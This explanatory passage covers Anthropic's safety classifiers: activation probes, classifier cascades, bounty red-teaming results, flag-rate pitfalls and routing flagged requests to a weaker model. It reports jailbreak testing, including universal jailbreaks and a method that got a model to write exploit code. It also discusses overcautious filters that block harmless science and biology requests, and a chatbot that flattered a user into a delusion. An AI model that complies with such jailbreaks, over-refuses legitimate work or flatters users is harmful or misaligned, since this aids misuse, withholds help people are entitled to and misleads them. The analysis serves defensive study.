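ψₜ is the list of activations from every layer of the model at token t. W is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number, and training sets both. The function σ turns the score zₜ, which can be any number, into a probability, and a score of 0 gives 50%.

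For example, suppose there are only two activations, ψₜ = (2, −1), with W = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 82%.

Scores for single tokens are noisy. A chemical name in a history essay might produce one very high score, and a filter that acted on it would cut off a harmless reply. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

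average score at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The filter averages token scores over a 16-token window before converting them to a probability of harm, so sustained evidence of harm counts for more than one alarming word. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 9, the average is (9 − 45)/16 = −2.25, which gives a probability of about 10%, whereas the 9 alone would give a probability above 99.9%. If all sixteen tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives the newest tokens the most weight, which requires storing one number instead of sixteen.

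Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about cleaning products, and only one goes on to ask for a poison gas. The opening would be labelled "harmless" once and "harmful" once, so ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm for an innocent question.

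Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to errors at tokens with high scores. The weight of each token is

weight at token t = e^(average score at t) / sum of e^(average score) over all tokens counted

If three average scores are −3, −3 and 3, the last gets 99.5% of the weight. So in a harmful conversation, the probe can score the innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, any confident alarm gets most of the weight and is penalised heavily. This makes sense because a single alarm is enough to block the rest of a reply.

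The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the large one. For an open model the size of Gemma 3 27B, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

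Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores matched the large classifier's less closely than the small classifier's did, so each could catch attacks that the other missed. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the same exchanges they used for testing, which may slightly overstate the benefit, although equal weights did nearly as well. The test also used recorded attacks that nobody had designed to beat the probe.

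Framing affects a model's internal representations, though these may be, as Anthropic argues, much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's replies. In Chowdhury and colleagues' study of role-play jailbreaks, the difference between the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests faded by the start of the answer.

### The final decision

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a large classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

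final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 1 and the threshold for blocking is 0. If the exchange is a student's question about how a nerve agent affects the body, the classifier might score it −3. The final score is then 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so the student gets an answer. If the classifier scores it 2, the final score is 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45, and the system blocks the reply.

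Anthropic puts the extra cost of the whole system at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The saving also matters for safety, because a company is more likely to leave a cheap filter on for all its traffic.

### Bounties for breaking the filters

To test each design, Anthropic offered outside red-teamers up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Each tester received eight forbidden questions about weapons and tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. A model judge used a list of key points to compare each answer with one from an unprotected model, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well. A method that worked on more than five of the eight was classed as a high-risk vulnerability.

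| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Running cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, two separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is about half that of the old design, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The same calculation gives about 15% for the final system. The results fit the claim that the newer designs are stronger, but don't establish it.

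The rules also changed between campaigns. For the cascades, Anthropic replaced half the questions, let testers send queries without using up credits, and showed them test questions with the grading criteria. Removing the credit limit could have encouraged casual attempts and so lowered the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, while the grading criteria could have made testers more effective and raised it. The systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers think this barely affected the comparison between the first two.

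The time attackers needed is also useful evidence. On the old design, testers found four methods that got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimate. On the exchange classifier they found one, which took 100 hours. In about 1,736 hours of testing on the final system, they found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got answers to all eight questions.

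The bounty on the first cascade also produced no universal jailbreak. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. A clean bounty result therefore shows what a particular group managed within the rules and time they had. The final system may be stronger, since Cunningham and colleagues report no equivalent expert success against it, but the experts' success against the first cascade is a good reason not to treat 1,736 hours of testing as proof.

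The thresholds also hide partial failures. A method that fully answered five of the eight questions would not count as high-risk, nor would one that gave 45% of the detail on all eight. Either might be enough for someone who needed only one of those answers.

During development and testing, the researchers found that ordinary software bugs could act as jailbreaks. A filter gives no protection if the product fails to send it part of the conversation, so developers have to test the whole product, not just the classifier.

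### What a low flag rate leaves out

The flag rate is the share of exchanges that a filter blocks. A filter with a flag rate of 0.38% blocks 3,800 of every million exchanges, and one with a rate of 0.05% blocks 500. Anthropic measured the lower rate by running the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, in a "shadow" test alongside the live product.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts everything the system flagged. Some of the 500 may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so at most 500 were false alarms. The fall from 0.38% also overstates how much the redesign helped. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final system.

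A filter that flags few exchanges overall can still flag a much larger share of some users' exchanges. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were about chemistry and all 500 flags fell on those, a chemistry student would lose one exchange in twenty on average, while someone planning a holiday would lose none.

Long conversations also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 50 exchanges would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one. If the chance per exchange were 0.38%, the chance for the whole conversation would be about 17%.

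The flag rate doesn't reveal how many harmful exchanges the filter missed. It combines correct alarms and false ones:

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, TPR is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags, and FPR is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. When p is tiny, false alarms can make up most of the flags. The table shows two imaginary filters that each read a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

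| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 20 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 405 | 480 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 80 |

The two filters have the same flag rate, but B misses sixteen times as many harmful exchanges. A low flag rate doesn't show that a filter catches harmful exchanges, since a filter that is switched off has a flag rate of zero.

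Developers could not easily detect the difference by checking a sample of the exchanges that got through. Filter B lets through 80 harmful exchanges among nearly a million, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Reviewers would also have to recognise the disguised ones. Developers therefore have to estimate misses by attacking their own filters, though their attacks may differ from those of real users.

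### Sending requests to a weaker model

A filter's mistakes matter less if its response is milder than a refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice.

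This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so up to 50,000 sessions in a million could include at least one answer from the weaker model. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons filter, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover many more subjects.

Many of these interventions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A small filter error or minor jailbreak should then expose only material inside the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

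Within days of the system's launch, Amazon researchers working outside Anthropic's own programme found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the start of July. Anthropic argued that the method allowed only routine defensive work, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

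The dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. Anthropic has since been drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Simply counting jailbreaks would give the Amazon method the same weight as a universal jailbreak.

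The wide margin was most noticeable in biology, where Fable 5 at first sent most requests to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, so that people could ask about lab results or symptoms with fewer interruptions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that virology and toxicology stayed blocked because they can serve both medicine and weapons. The cut suggests that most of the earlier switches were unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the narrower filter misses more harmful requests.

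Switching models also makes a product harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5, because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. A score may then combine results from both models.

The text of a request doesn't always show whether it is safe to answer, because a security engineer and a criminal could ask the same question. Anthropic handles this partly by checking who is asking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November releases as the same underlying model. Fable has the cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

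A filter that reads one exchange at a time can also miss an attack spread over many separate conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks. Its staff can then look for patterns that no single exchange contains. This somewhat reduces users' privacy, although the company logs every time a person looks at the data.

### The pause of November 2026

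Filters have not improved as fast as the models they protect. On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he leads, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, as one of several steps to slow down. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

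The release pause has no fixed length, since it depends on the filters. It is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident led to that delay.

A more capable model can need a better filter even if attackers don't become more skilled. Suppose a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests. Those misses may do little harm when the model's answers add little to what a search engine provides, but they would be much more serious if the next model could guide someone through a whole cyberattack. A universal jailbreak would be worse, because it could give access to all of the model's dangerous abilities.

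### Filters at other laboratories

OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's 2025 documents, write that a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak or harm rather than for a topic.

Each approach has a likely weakness. A topic filter has to pass every biology student's homework to the second stage, which makes the system more expensive to run. It could also miss a biology request disguised by a metaphor. A filter trained to find jailbreaks can ignore most homework, but it depends more on its training data including similar attacks. No published test has compared the two on the same traffic, so these weaknesses are inferred from the filters' designs.

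Google's probes for hacking requests are closer to the first stage of Anthropic's final system. Most businesses that build on someone else's model can't access its activations, so they can add a separate classifier that reads the whole exchange, but not a probe.

### Conversations the filter would let through

The questions in Anthropic's bounties and the rules behind the classifiers all concerned weapons, so the result doesn't extend to most of the harmful requests in the poetry studies, which covered twelve kinds of harm. Because the testers used metaphors and riddles, an exchange classifier should help against weapons requests written as poems, but Cunningham and colleagues did not measure verse separately.

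A narrow filter should interfere less with fiction than activation capping, which can blunt even a harmless scene. A filter for weapons instructions should allow a villain's threats, a vampire's manners and a ship's navigator who has never heard of the moons of Mars, and should intervene only if the character starts to give usable instructions.

For the same reason, the filter would not have helped Allan Brooks. His conversations were about mathematics and his own importance, and rules about weapons do not forbid a chatbot from calling a worthless formula a great discovery. The probe and the classifier, however accurate, would not flag flattery or a shared delusion.

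Developers could write new rules and train a similar filter for delusions, but this would be harder. The researchers who labelled the logs of delusional conversations agreed with one another only moderately, so the training labels would be less reliable. The evidence may also be spread over weeks. An encouraging reply that would be reasonable on its own can be harmful after forty-nine others. The recorded exchanges used to test Anthropic's probe were limited to 20,000 tokens, while Brooks's transcripts ran to more than a million words.

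Blocking is also a poor response to someone who is frightened or deluded, because they still need a reply. The filter would have to hand the conversation to a model that could give a better reply. When a filter blocks a recipe for a nerve agent, by contrast, the user loses something they should not have had.
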